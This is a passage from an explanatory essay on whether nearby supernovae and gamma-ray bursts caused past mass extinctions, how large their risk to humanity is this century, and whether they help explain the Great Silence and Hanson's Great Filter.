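A different kind of supernova, Type Ia, happens when a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a lighter star) explodes. Fields and colleagues estimate that these are ten times rarer near the Sun, and Ciabattini and colleagues put their danger distance at about 100 parsecs. Together, these estimates would imply about 25 extinction-level events in the past 500 million years, but the fossil record shows only five major mass extinctions. So either the danger distance is less than 100 parsecs, or losing that much ozone rarely causes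 a major mass extinction.

### Traces in the sea floor and the fossil record

Supernovae have certainly exploded near Earth. The evidence is iron-60, a radioactive form of iron that massive stars make and scatter when they explode. Half of it decays every 2.6 million years, so any that was present when Earth formed disappeared long ago. *Recent progress on interstellar radionuclides on Earth and the Moon* (Koll, Fichter and colleagues, 2025) reviews finds of iron-60 in deep-sea crusts and sediments, Antarctic snow and lunar soil. Researchers have repeatedly detected an influx from 2 to 3 million years ago. The date of an earlier influx is less certain. One crust shows a peak 6.3 million years ago, while another set of samples points to a date between 6.5 and 8.7 million years ago.

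Neither influx looks like an extinction-level event. Fields and colleagues place the more recent explosion 50 to 100 parsecs away, where the modelled ozone loss is 2% to 17%. The iron kept arriving for about a million years, which is hard to explain with a single shell of debris sweeping past. Koll and colleagues discuss the alternative that several supernovae filled the surrounding gas with iron-60 and the Sun travelled through it.

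Another supernova may have exploded near Earth about 10 million years ago. Pacific crusts from that time contain extra beryllium-10, which cosmic rays make in the upper atmosphere. In *The late Miocene 10Be anomaly and the possibility of a supernova*, Maconi, Alves and colleagues (2025) traced the paths of 2,725 star clusters back in time and found a 68% chance of at least one supernova within 100 parsecs in that period. The chance of one within 35 parsecs was only about 1%, and none of the clusters came within 20 parsecs. A change in ocean currents could also explain the beryllium.

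Iron-60 can't show whether a supernova caused any of the great extinctions, because only about 7% of it is left after 10 million years. The arguments linking supernovae to those older extinctions are much less direct.

The better-developed case concerns the end of the Devonian period, about 359 million years ago. Plant spores from that time have malformed spines and dark walls, which is consistent with damage from ultraviolet light. The extinctions lasted at least thousands of years, too long for a gamma-ray burst to explain, but Fields and colleagues point out that cosmic rays from a supernova could irradiate Earth for up to 100,000 years. They propose that one or more supernovae exploded about 20 parsecs away.

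There are also earthly explanations. The team that studied the spores blamed a warming climate, in which storms carried water vapour into the lower stratosphere and set off reactions that destroy ozone. Fields and colleagues object that each episode would last about a week and affect only a limited area, well below the bulk of the ozone layer. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out other earthly explanations. *Volcanic related methylmercury poisoning* (Rakociński, Marynowski and colleagues, 2020), for instance, suggests that volcanoes poisoned the sea.

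The supernova's distance is also a problem. Thomas and Yelland think that a supernova at 20 parsecs might have done more harm than the end-Devonian record shows, and suggest a distance of up to 50 parsecs. Supernovae are more frequent within that larger distance, but Thomas and Yelland also write that the effects at 50 parsecs might not be obvious in the fossil record, so a more distant supernova is a weaker explanation for the extinction.

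One test for a nearby supernova in the Devonian is to look for plutonium-244 in rocks of that age. Its half-life is about 80 million years, so 4% of any that arrived then should survive, and Earth has no natural background of it. Fields and colleagues predict up to 30,000 atoms per square centimetre from a supernova at 20 parsecs, if supernovae are the main source of plutonium. However, *Radioactive Stardust From an Ancient Cosmic Blast Is Still Raining on Earth* (Starr, 2026) reports that plutonium on the ocean floor may come from a collision of neutron stars more than 100 million years ago. If such collisions make most plutonium-244, finding none in Devonian rocks would not rule out a supernova. *Reconstructing Cosmic History and Earth's Evolution From Cosmic Explosions* (Williams, 2026) describes a new project, led by the physicist Anton Wallner, that aims to reconstruct nearby explosions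 over the past 500 million years, a period that includes the Devonian and the late Ordovician.

The Ordovician case is weaker. In 2004, Adrian Melott and colleagues proposed that a gamma-ray burst started that extinction, which killed about 85% of marine species. They noted that trilobites that spent part of their lives near the surface fared worse than those in deep water, as expected if extra ultraviolet had reached the surface. But a burst leaves no debris. The extinction also came in two pulses, and a decade of ozone loss cannot account for both. *Causes of global extinctions in the history of life* lists ice ages, changes in sea level, low oxygen and volcanoes as possible causes.

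Quintana and colleagues write that their supernova rate is consistent with one or both of these extinctions. The Royal Astronomical Society's press release on the work, *Violent supernovae 'triggered at least two Earth extinctions'*, makes a much stronger claim. At 2.5 supernovae per billion years, the chance of at least one within 20 parsecs in the past 500 million years is 71%, and the chance of two or more is 36%. At 1 per billion years, the chances are 39% and 9%. As with bursts, the rate alone can't tie an explosion to a particular extinction. Even at the higher rate, the chance that a supernova occurred in any particular million years, such as the one around the end of the Devonian, is only 0.25%.

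### From rates to odds for this century

A billion years is 10 million centuries, so 2.5 supernovae per billion years is a chance of 1 in 4 million per century. Piran and Jimenez's 50% chance of an extinction-level gamma-ray burst in 500 million years is about 1 in 7 million per century.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance per century of losing 30% of the ozone layer at 1 in 5 million from supernovae and 1 in 2.5 million from gamma-ray bursts. These figures match the two supernovae and four bursts per billion years in Melott and Thomas's census, which is probably their source. If so, the burst figure is likely too high, because it depends mostly on the census's doubtful rate for short bursts. Most estimates for long bursts alone are between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 25 million.

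The fossil record gives a rough check on Ord's two rates, which together imply about three extinction-level explosions in the past 540 million years. There were five major mass extinctions in that time, and an asteroid probably caused the one that killed the dinosaurs. Explosions could have caused three of the other four, but no direct evidence links them to any. More likely, the rates are too high or a 30% ozone loss is often survivable.

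All these figures are long-run averages, but we can better estimate the risk for the coming century by looking for nearby stars that are close to exploding. A star about to undergo core collapse is massive and very bright, so one within 20 parsecs would be hard to miss, and there is none. Spica, one of the nearest stars heavy enough to explode this way, is about 77 parsecs away, and Betelgeuse, which is much closer to exploding, is more than twice as far. Even if a star exploded at 20 parsecs, the light and X-rays would arrive first and the worst of the cosmic rays perhaps a century or more later, which would leave people time to prepare.

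Gamma-ray bursts are harder to rule out than nearby supernovae, because a dangerous burst could come from several kiloparsecs away, from behind dust, or from a pair of neutron stars too faint to see. Ord therefore treats the risk from bursts this century as only moderately lower than in an average century.

Losing the ozone would also probably not end humanity. Ord's final estimate for an existential catastrophe from stellar explosions is 1 in a billion this century. The two ozone figures add up to 1 in 1.7 million, which implies that humanity would have about a 1 in 600 chance of failing to recover if it lost the ozone. With supernovae ruled out for now, the chance is 1 in 400. Ord gives the final figures only as orders of magnitude, so these ratios are rough too.

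A roughly 1 in 500 chance that such an explosion would end humanity seems reasonable for a gamma-ray burst, since people would have to adapt for only about a decade. A close supernova would be worse, because farming might have to cope with a thin ozone layer for centuries. Nobody has modelled either outcome for a modern society, so the figure is a judgement. It hardly affects the conclusion, though, because even if every such explosion were certain to end humanity, Ord's rates would put the risk at no more than 1 in 1.7 million per century.

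### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

Stellar explosions are only one natural hazard, and there may be others that nobody has discovered. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found a way to limit all of them at once. Suppose natural causes have a constant chance $\mu$ of wiping out humanity in any year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of lasting that long is

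$$(1-\mu)^{200{,}000} \approx e^{-200{,}000\,\mu}$$

If $\mu$ were large, our survival would be an extraordinary fluke. Setting this expression equal to a probability $p$ and solving gives

$$\mu \approx \frac{-\ln p}{200{,}000}$$

For $p$ = 1 in a million, $\mu$ is about 1 in 14,000 per year, so if the risk had been that high or higher, humanity would have had at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. For $p$ = 10%, $\mu$ is 1 in 87,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall report these two bounds, which equal about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870 per century. Using the roughly two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* tightens the second bound to 1 in 8,700 per century.

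*The Precipice* uses the same reasoning with a different cut-off. A risk of 0.34% per century would have given humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, so Ord treats that as an upper bound and puts the best guess below 0.05%.

These limits are far weaker than the ones from astronomy for supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, but they are useful because they don't require a list of hazards. They assume that the danger has stayed roughly constant, and they can't cover hazards that began recently.

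### Would we be here to notice?

The obvious objection is that any species asking how long it has survived must have survived so far, so it could not have observed anything else. Disasters that would have prevented us from existing are missing from our past, however common they are elsewhere. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

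A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a type of disaster has a chance $P$ of striking during some period, and a chance $Q$ of killing off our ancestors if it does. Among the worlds where observers remain, the share with such a disaster in their past is

$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

With $P$ = 50% and $Q$ = 90%, that share is 9%, so survivors would see the disaster in their records less than a fifth as often as it happens. If $Q$ is close to zero, there is almost no bias. A 30% ozone loss would probably leave most lineages alive, so the direct bias should be small. However, a mass extinction could also prevent humans from appearing by changing the course of evolution.

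In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when Earth formed to limit the rate of disasters that destroy whole regions of space, because survivorship cannot distort this evidence. If such disasters strike a region at random, once every $\tau$ years on average, the region has a chance $e^{-t/\tau}$ of lasting until time $t$. If $\tau$ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The time observers take to evolve does not affect this result, because $e^{-(t_p+t_o)/\tau}$ splits into one factor for the planet's formation time $t_p$ and another for the wait $t_o$ until someone makes the observation. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that $\tau$ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.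 The second limit corresponds to a risk of at most about 1 in 11 million per century.

This argument is of little use for estimating the risk from exploding stars, because it applies only to disasters that permanently prevent habitable planets from forming in a region. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light, would do this, but a planet that formed after a supernova would be unharmed. Tegmark and Bostrom also say that their bound excludes natural disasters that don't sterilize a planet, so it doesn't cover nearly everything that a burst or supernova could do to humanity.

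Earth's fossil record could understate the rate of close supernovae, because we could only be here to read it if none had wiped out our ancestors (a bias called the anthropic shadow). Astronomers avoid this bias by measuring the rates of stellar explosions directly. Quintana and colleagues counted living stars of the kind that become supernovae, and gamma-ray burst rates come from observations of other galaxies. Neither measurement depends on whether Earth has been lucky.

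The 200,000-year argument has no such census to support it, so it is more vulnerable to survivorship bias. If humans could have asked the question only after 200,000 years, every species in our position would see the same record of survival, whatever the actual risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall judge that the bias is unlikely to change their bounds, partly because other species have similar extinction rates. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. We can count their extinctions without the same bias because our existence doesn't depend on their survival.

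Ord puts the total natural risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total human-made risk at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. He therefore argues that people should concentrate on the human-made dangers, which are too new for a long record of survival to put an upper limit on their risk.

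## Whether these explosions explain why no other civilizations are seen

A civilization able to travel between stars could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, even in slow ships. The Galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so if anyone had set out long ago, their descendants or machines should have reached us. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defines the Fermi paradox by this mismatch. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the problem over lunch in 1950. The related failure to find signs of technology elsewhere in the Galaxy is called the Great Silence.

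Some researchers doubt that the absence of visible civilizations needs much explanation. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled planets where life advances and relapses at random, then calculated the chance that a signal would have reached Earth during the 65 years in which we could have detected one. Even with plenty of habitable planets, the median chance was below 42%, and it was below 6% if life elsewhere takes about as long to develop as it did on Earth. This is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals but a weaker one for the Fermi paradox itself, because the model's civilizations never settle other planets, and a single one that did could fill the Galaxy.

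In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that something must make it extremely rare for dead matter to become a civilization that spreads through space. He illustrated this with eleven steps that each cut the number of candidates a hundredfold on average. Together they would reduce $10^{22}$ stars, about as many as the observable universe contains, to one. Gamma-ray bursts may be part of this filter because they were more common in the past and could have repeatedly set life back.

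### A clock that bursts reset

The best-known version of the idea comes from James Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*. Astronomers see about 300 bursts a year, and Annis assumed about a billion galaxies in the observable universe, which gives each galaxy one burst every 3 million years on average. Annis then supposed that the rate falls over time as galaxies form fewer stars:

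$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $\tau$ = 2.5 billion years, bursts in a galaxy were a few million years apart ten billion years ago and are 220 million years apart today.

This explanation depends on each burst killing most land life throughout its galaxy. Annis estimated that land animals need about 200 million years to produce intelligence, half to evolve sufficiently complex bodies and brains and half to evolve intelligence from there. Each burst would restart this process. Civilizations could not arise while bursts came more often than every 200 million years, but the gaps are now long enough for civilizations to appear all over the Galaxy at about the same time. Annis compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing once the temperature drops low enough. On this account, other civilizations exist but haven't had time to reach Earth.

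Ćirković argues in *Cosmic Irony* that we could hardly live at any time other than this brief transition, so it isn't suspicious that we do. Before it, bursts would have prevented us from evolving, and after it, older civilizations would already occupy the Galaxy.

Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, turned the idea into a simulation of a billion stars. The simulation gave each planet a random time for intelligence to evolve, between 100 million and 100 billion years, and each galactic catastrophe had a probability $Q$ of resetting the planet's clock. When $Q$ was small, planets reached intelligence independently of one another, but when $Q$ was large, the number of planets with intelligence rose in steps, and almost none of them were much older than Earth. The model predicts that simple life is widespread, that no civilization is much older than ours, and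 that most of Earth's mass extinctions coincided with radiation from space, traces of which might remain on the Moon's surface. Nobody has yet tied any extinction to a burst.

The timing works less well than it first appears, because random bursts sometimes leave long gaps even when the average gap is short. If the rate is $r$, the chance that a burst is followed by a quiet spell of at least $W$ is $e^{-rW}$. Adding this up over Annis's falling rate gives an expected number of quiet spells so far of about

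$$\frac{\tau}{W}\,e^{-W/g}$$

where $g$ is the current average gap of 220 million years. For $W$ = 200 million years, the answer is five, and the first would probably have come around three billion years ago. A civilization that arose then would have had ample time to fill the Galaxy, since Annis accepts that bursts probably wouldn't kill an advanced civilization. If intelligence needs 400 million years on land, which Annis considers an overestimate, the expected number drops to one and the timing looks reasonable again.

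The value of $\tau$ matters even more. Ćirković and Vukotić used 5 billion years. In Annis's calculation, that would mean a burst every 21 million years today, far too often for humans to have evolved.

### Hanson's reply and the reach of a burst

Hanson (1999), in *Re: Possible solution to Fermi's Paradox?*, called bursts a plausible but fairly weak part of the filter. The radiation would not directly harm life in the sea, under rocks or on the far side of the planet. Annis's model also requires that civilizations evolve on land, and that land animals take just as long to produce one no matter how advanced the surviving sea life is. Hanson argued that if bursts were the only obstacle, life appeared early on most planets, and civilizations expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, then civilizations would have filled most of the universe by now.

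The point about the far side of the planet is weaker than it looks, because ozone loss can spread well beyond the side the burst hits. The argument about expansion has become stronger, because Li and Zhang's results suggest that about half of galaxies were already safe from frequent bursts more than nine billion years ago. Even if our Galaxy became safe only recently, civilizations in many others would have had a long head start. In another paper, which Hanson mentions, Annis searched 137 galaxies for any where a civilization was using most of the starlight and found none.

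Bursts are also too weak, and their beams too narrow, to cause extinctions across the whole Galaxy, which Annis's explanation requires. Annis considers a burst at the Galactic centre and gives a typical energy of $10^{52}$ erg. By the fluence formula, Earth would receive about 1.3 kJ/m² from such a burst, about 1/75 of an extinction-level dose. Ćirković cites a lethal radius of 14 kpc, but at that distance even a $10^{53.5}$ erg burst would deliver only about 13 kJ/m², enough to destroy about 15% of the ozone. That burst would deliver an extinction-level dose out to 5 kpc, which covers a large part of the Galaxy but not all of it.

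Most planets within that range would escape too, because they would lie outside the jets. This undermines the most important feature of the phase-transition model, which is that bursts synchronize extinctions across the Galaxy. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) describes them as doing so on all potentially habitable planets to within about 10,000 years, the travel time it allows for the radiation. But the jets cover about 0.4% of the sky, so one burst hits at most that share of the Galaxy's planets on average. In Ćirković and Vukotić's terms, $Q$ is no more than 0.004, whereas their explanation of the silence needs a large $Q$. They treat bursts as a stand-in for any disaster that affects much of the Galaxy at once, so the model could still work if someone found a better candidate.

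The burst counts already allow for beaming, so beaming doesn't make an individual planet safer than they imply. But it means planets are hit at different times, so some always escape by chance. Even if planets were hit by an average of ten extinction-level bursts in 200 million years, one in 22,000 would be hit by none, and the Galaxy has around 100 billion stars. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same objection to asteroids and supervolcanoes as explanations for why we see no other civilizations, since some civilizations would get lucky and go on to colonize space.

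Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, agree that it would take several bursts to reset a large region. They report an estimate of 0.2 extinction-level bursts per billion years at Earth today and 1 per billion years when Earth formed. That decline is close to the one Annis assumed, but even at the earlier rate, bursts came a billion years apart on average, five times as long as Annis thought intelligence needs. If these rates are right, our part of the Galaxy passed the transition before Earth existed. Wilman and colleagues still want new simulations that track the Galaxy's growth and changes in its planets' atmospheres.

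### How much of our history was at risk

Annis assumed that life on land is always vulnerable to gamma-ray bursts. Sade and colleagues checked this for our own ancestors and found that a burst would have exposed them to dangerous ultraviolet only if it had happened during a small part of their history.

Until about 540 million years ago, Earth had no lasting ozone layer for life to depend on. Our ancestors then lived in water until 375 to 350 million years ago. At some point between 300 and 250 million years ago, they became mostly nocturnal or burrowing, and they stayed that way until 66 to 52 million years ago. This helped them avoid predators and would also have kept them out of the sun. They were therefore exposed for only 100 to 200 million of the last 540 million years.

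Sade and colleagues then redrew Piran and Jimenez's map of the Galaxy using these shorter periods. They call the risk moderate where a planet can expect between 0.5 and 1.5 extinction-level bursts while its land life is exposed. This moderate-risk zone reaches 5.5 kpc from the Galactic centre with 200 million years of exposure, but only 2.2 kpc with 100 million. Earth is well outside the zone in both cases. The shrinking of the zone is more convincing than its location, because the map relies on Piran and Jimenez's doubtful assumption of uniform metallicity.

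The argument also assumes that an animal protected from ultraviolet survives the burst. But nocturnal mammals still need insects or plants to eat, and fish still need plankton. Sade and colleagues leave open whether our ancestors would have survived the collapse of the food chain. In Neale and Thomas's model, ocean photosynthesis drops only slightly, so marine food chains might not collapse, though land plants would probably suffer more.

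The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was a harsher test, since it blocked the sunlight that plants needed. Our ancestors survived, but survivorship bias makes that weak evidence. The survival of several other groups of mammals, along with birds, turtles and crocodiles, is stronger evidence.

If shelter gave our ancestors no protection, they were exposed for the full 540 million years rather than 200 million. Sade and colleagues expect 0.35 extinction-level bursts per 200 million years at Earth's distance from the galactic centre, which is towards the upper end of published estimates. That comes to 0.95 bursts over 540 million years, with a 39% chance of avoiding them all, compared with 70% over 200 million years. So the assumption about food chains matters for the map, but it makes the filter less than twice as strong.

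Even a burst that wiped out our lineage might only have delayed the evolution of intelligence. Sade and colleagues estimate that evolution would have needed no more than about 100 million years to recover, so bursts would have to come more often than every 100 to 200 million years to prevent intelligence permanently. This estimate is the most doubtful part of their case, because human-like intelligence has evolved only once and might not evolve again. But if it is that unlikely to evolve, its evolution is a strong filter even without bursts.

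### Explosions that kill everything

A sterilizing event would be a much more complete obstacle, since life would have to start again from nothing. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, estimated how often this happens across the universe. They set the sterilizing fluence at $10^{14}$ erg/cm², which is a million times the extinction-level dose but only about one-fortieth of the fluence needed to boil Earth's oceans. A supernova delivers that much within 0.3 parsecs, and a gamma-ray burst within 12 parsecs. In a galaxy like ours, a planet would be exposed to an average of about $10^{-5}$ such supernovae and $10^{-6}$ such bursts per billion years.

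The supernova figure agrees with the local star counts. The rate of 1 to 4 supernovae per billion years within 20 parsecs scales down to between $0.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ per billion years within 0.3 parsecs.

Barnes and colleagues applied these distances to EAGLE, a simulation of galaxy formation in a cube of space about 100 million parsecs across. Supernovae were the main danger in the early universe. Between redshifts 5 and 8, when the universe was roughly a billion years old, the average habitable planet faced close to one sterilizing supernova per billion years. For the past five or six billion years, the greater danger has been another star passing close enough to disrupt a planet's orbit, but this happens to a given planet less than once per 10 trillion years. In today's Milky Way, about 0.1% of stars have experienced a sterilizing explosion or such an encounter.

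Quasars, the bright cores of galaxies where giant black holes swallow gas, did far more damage in the simulation. They stripped the atmospheres from 5–30% of planets in galaxies with roughly one to ten times the Milky Way's total mass. Barnes and colleagues find these shares surprisingly high and suspect the simulation may exaggerate how fast the black holes grow or how long the quasars shine.

If a runaway greenhouse effect allowed explosions to sterilize planets from ten times as far away, sterilizing explosions would be a thousand times as frequent. A planet would then face about a 1% chance of a sterilizing supernova per billion years, so most planets would still go ten billion years without one.

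### How much of the filter could it be?

Hanson ended the objections to Annis by asking how much of the filter could be due to bursts. We can answer this by treating bursts as independent random events. If a planet can expect $N$ extinction-level bursts in the time intelligence needs to evolve, the chance that none occurs is $e^{-N}$, so bursts reduce the number of planets where intelligence evolves by a factor of $e^N$. The table uses Annis's figure of 200 million years for this time, which is also Sade and colleagues' longer estimate of how long our ancestors were exposed.

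| Bursts expected in 200 million years | Average time between bursts | Share of planets with none | Strength of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 billion years | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.35 | 570 million years | 70% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 67 million years | 5% | 20 |
| 4.6 | 43 million years | 1% | 100 |
| 51 | 4 million years | $10^{-22}$ | $10^{22}$ |

The top two rows cover most estimates for Earth. The third is close to the worst case in Spinelli and colleagues' model, 7.4 long bursts per 500 million years at 17 kpc from the centre. Bursts therefore act as a filter by a factor of about 1.1 to 20, depending on the location. Even a factor of 20 is smaller than one of Hanson's eleven steps. To account for the whole filter, bursts would have to strike each planet about every 4 million years, about 145 times as often as Sade and colleagues estimate for Earth. The early Galaxy Annis describes came close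 to that rate, but the filter would have had to stay that strong until very recently.

These factors probably overstate the effect. They are calculated as if a single burst ended a planet's chances of producing a civilization, but one could still arise later, since a planet may have billions of years available. At 3 expected bursts per 200 million years, about 80% of planets would still get at least one burst-free stretch of 200 million years within two billion years. The calculation also counts every extinction-level burst as a complete reset of land life, though a 30% ozone loss might not cause one. Life could not return quickly after a sterilizing explosion, but if such explosions have affected only 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars, they add a factor of just 1.001.

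### What this means for humanity's future

Hanson and Bostrom argue that we should hope the filter is behind us. If life almost never gets as far as we have, it is unsurprising that we see no other civilizations, and humanity may have a long future. If it often gets this far, nearly every civilization must fail before it spreads, and ours probably will too. Evidence that gamma-ray bursts were a strong filter would have been good news, because humanity would already have passed most of it.

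Bursts filter by a factor of only 1.1 to 20, which offers little reassurance. If the whole filter is 22 factors of ten, bursts supply at most 1.3 of them, and probably about 0.15 for planets like ours. The rest does not have to lie ahead of us. Hanson thinks most of it probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, in steps such as the origin of life or of complex cells, each of which might take 30 billion years on average. But bursts give us no extra reason to believe that.

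The phase-transition model requires something to have held back life across the whole Galaxy until recently, and bursts can't do that. If the model were right, no civilization would have had time to spread yet, so our not seeing any would not be a warning about what happens to civilizations like ours.

Bursts are not a serious obstacle in our future either. Hanson suggests that a civilization like ours could start spreading through space within a million years. At Sade and colleagues' rate for Earth, the chance of an extinction-level burst in that time is about 0.2%.
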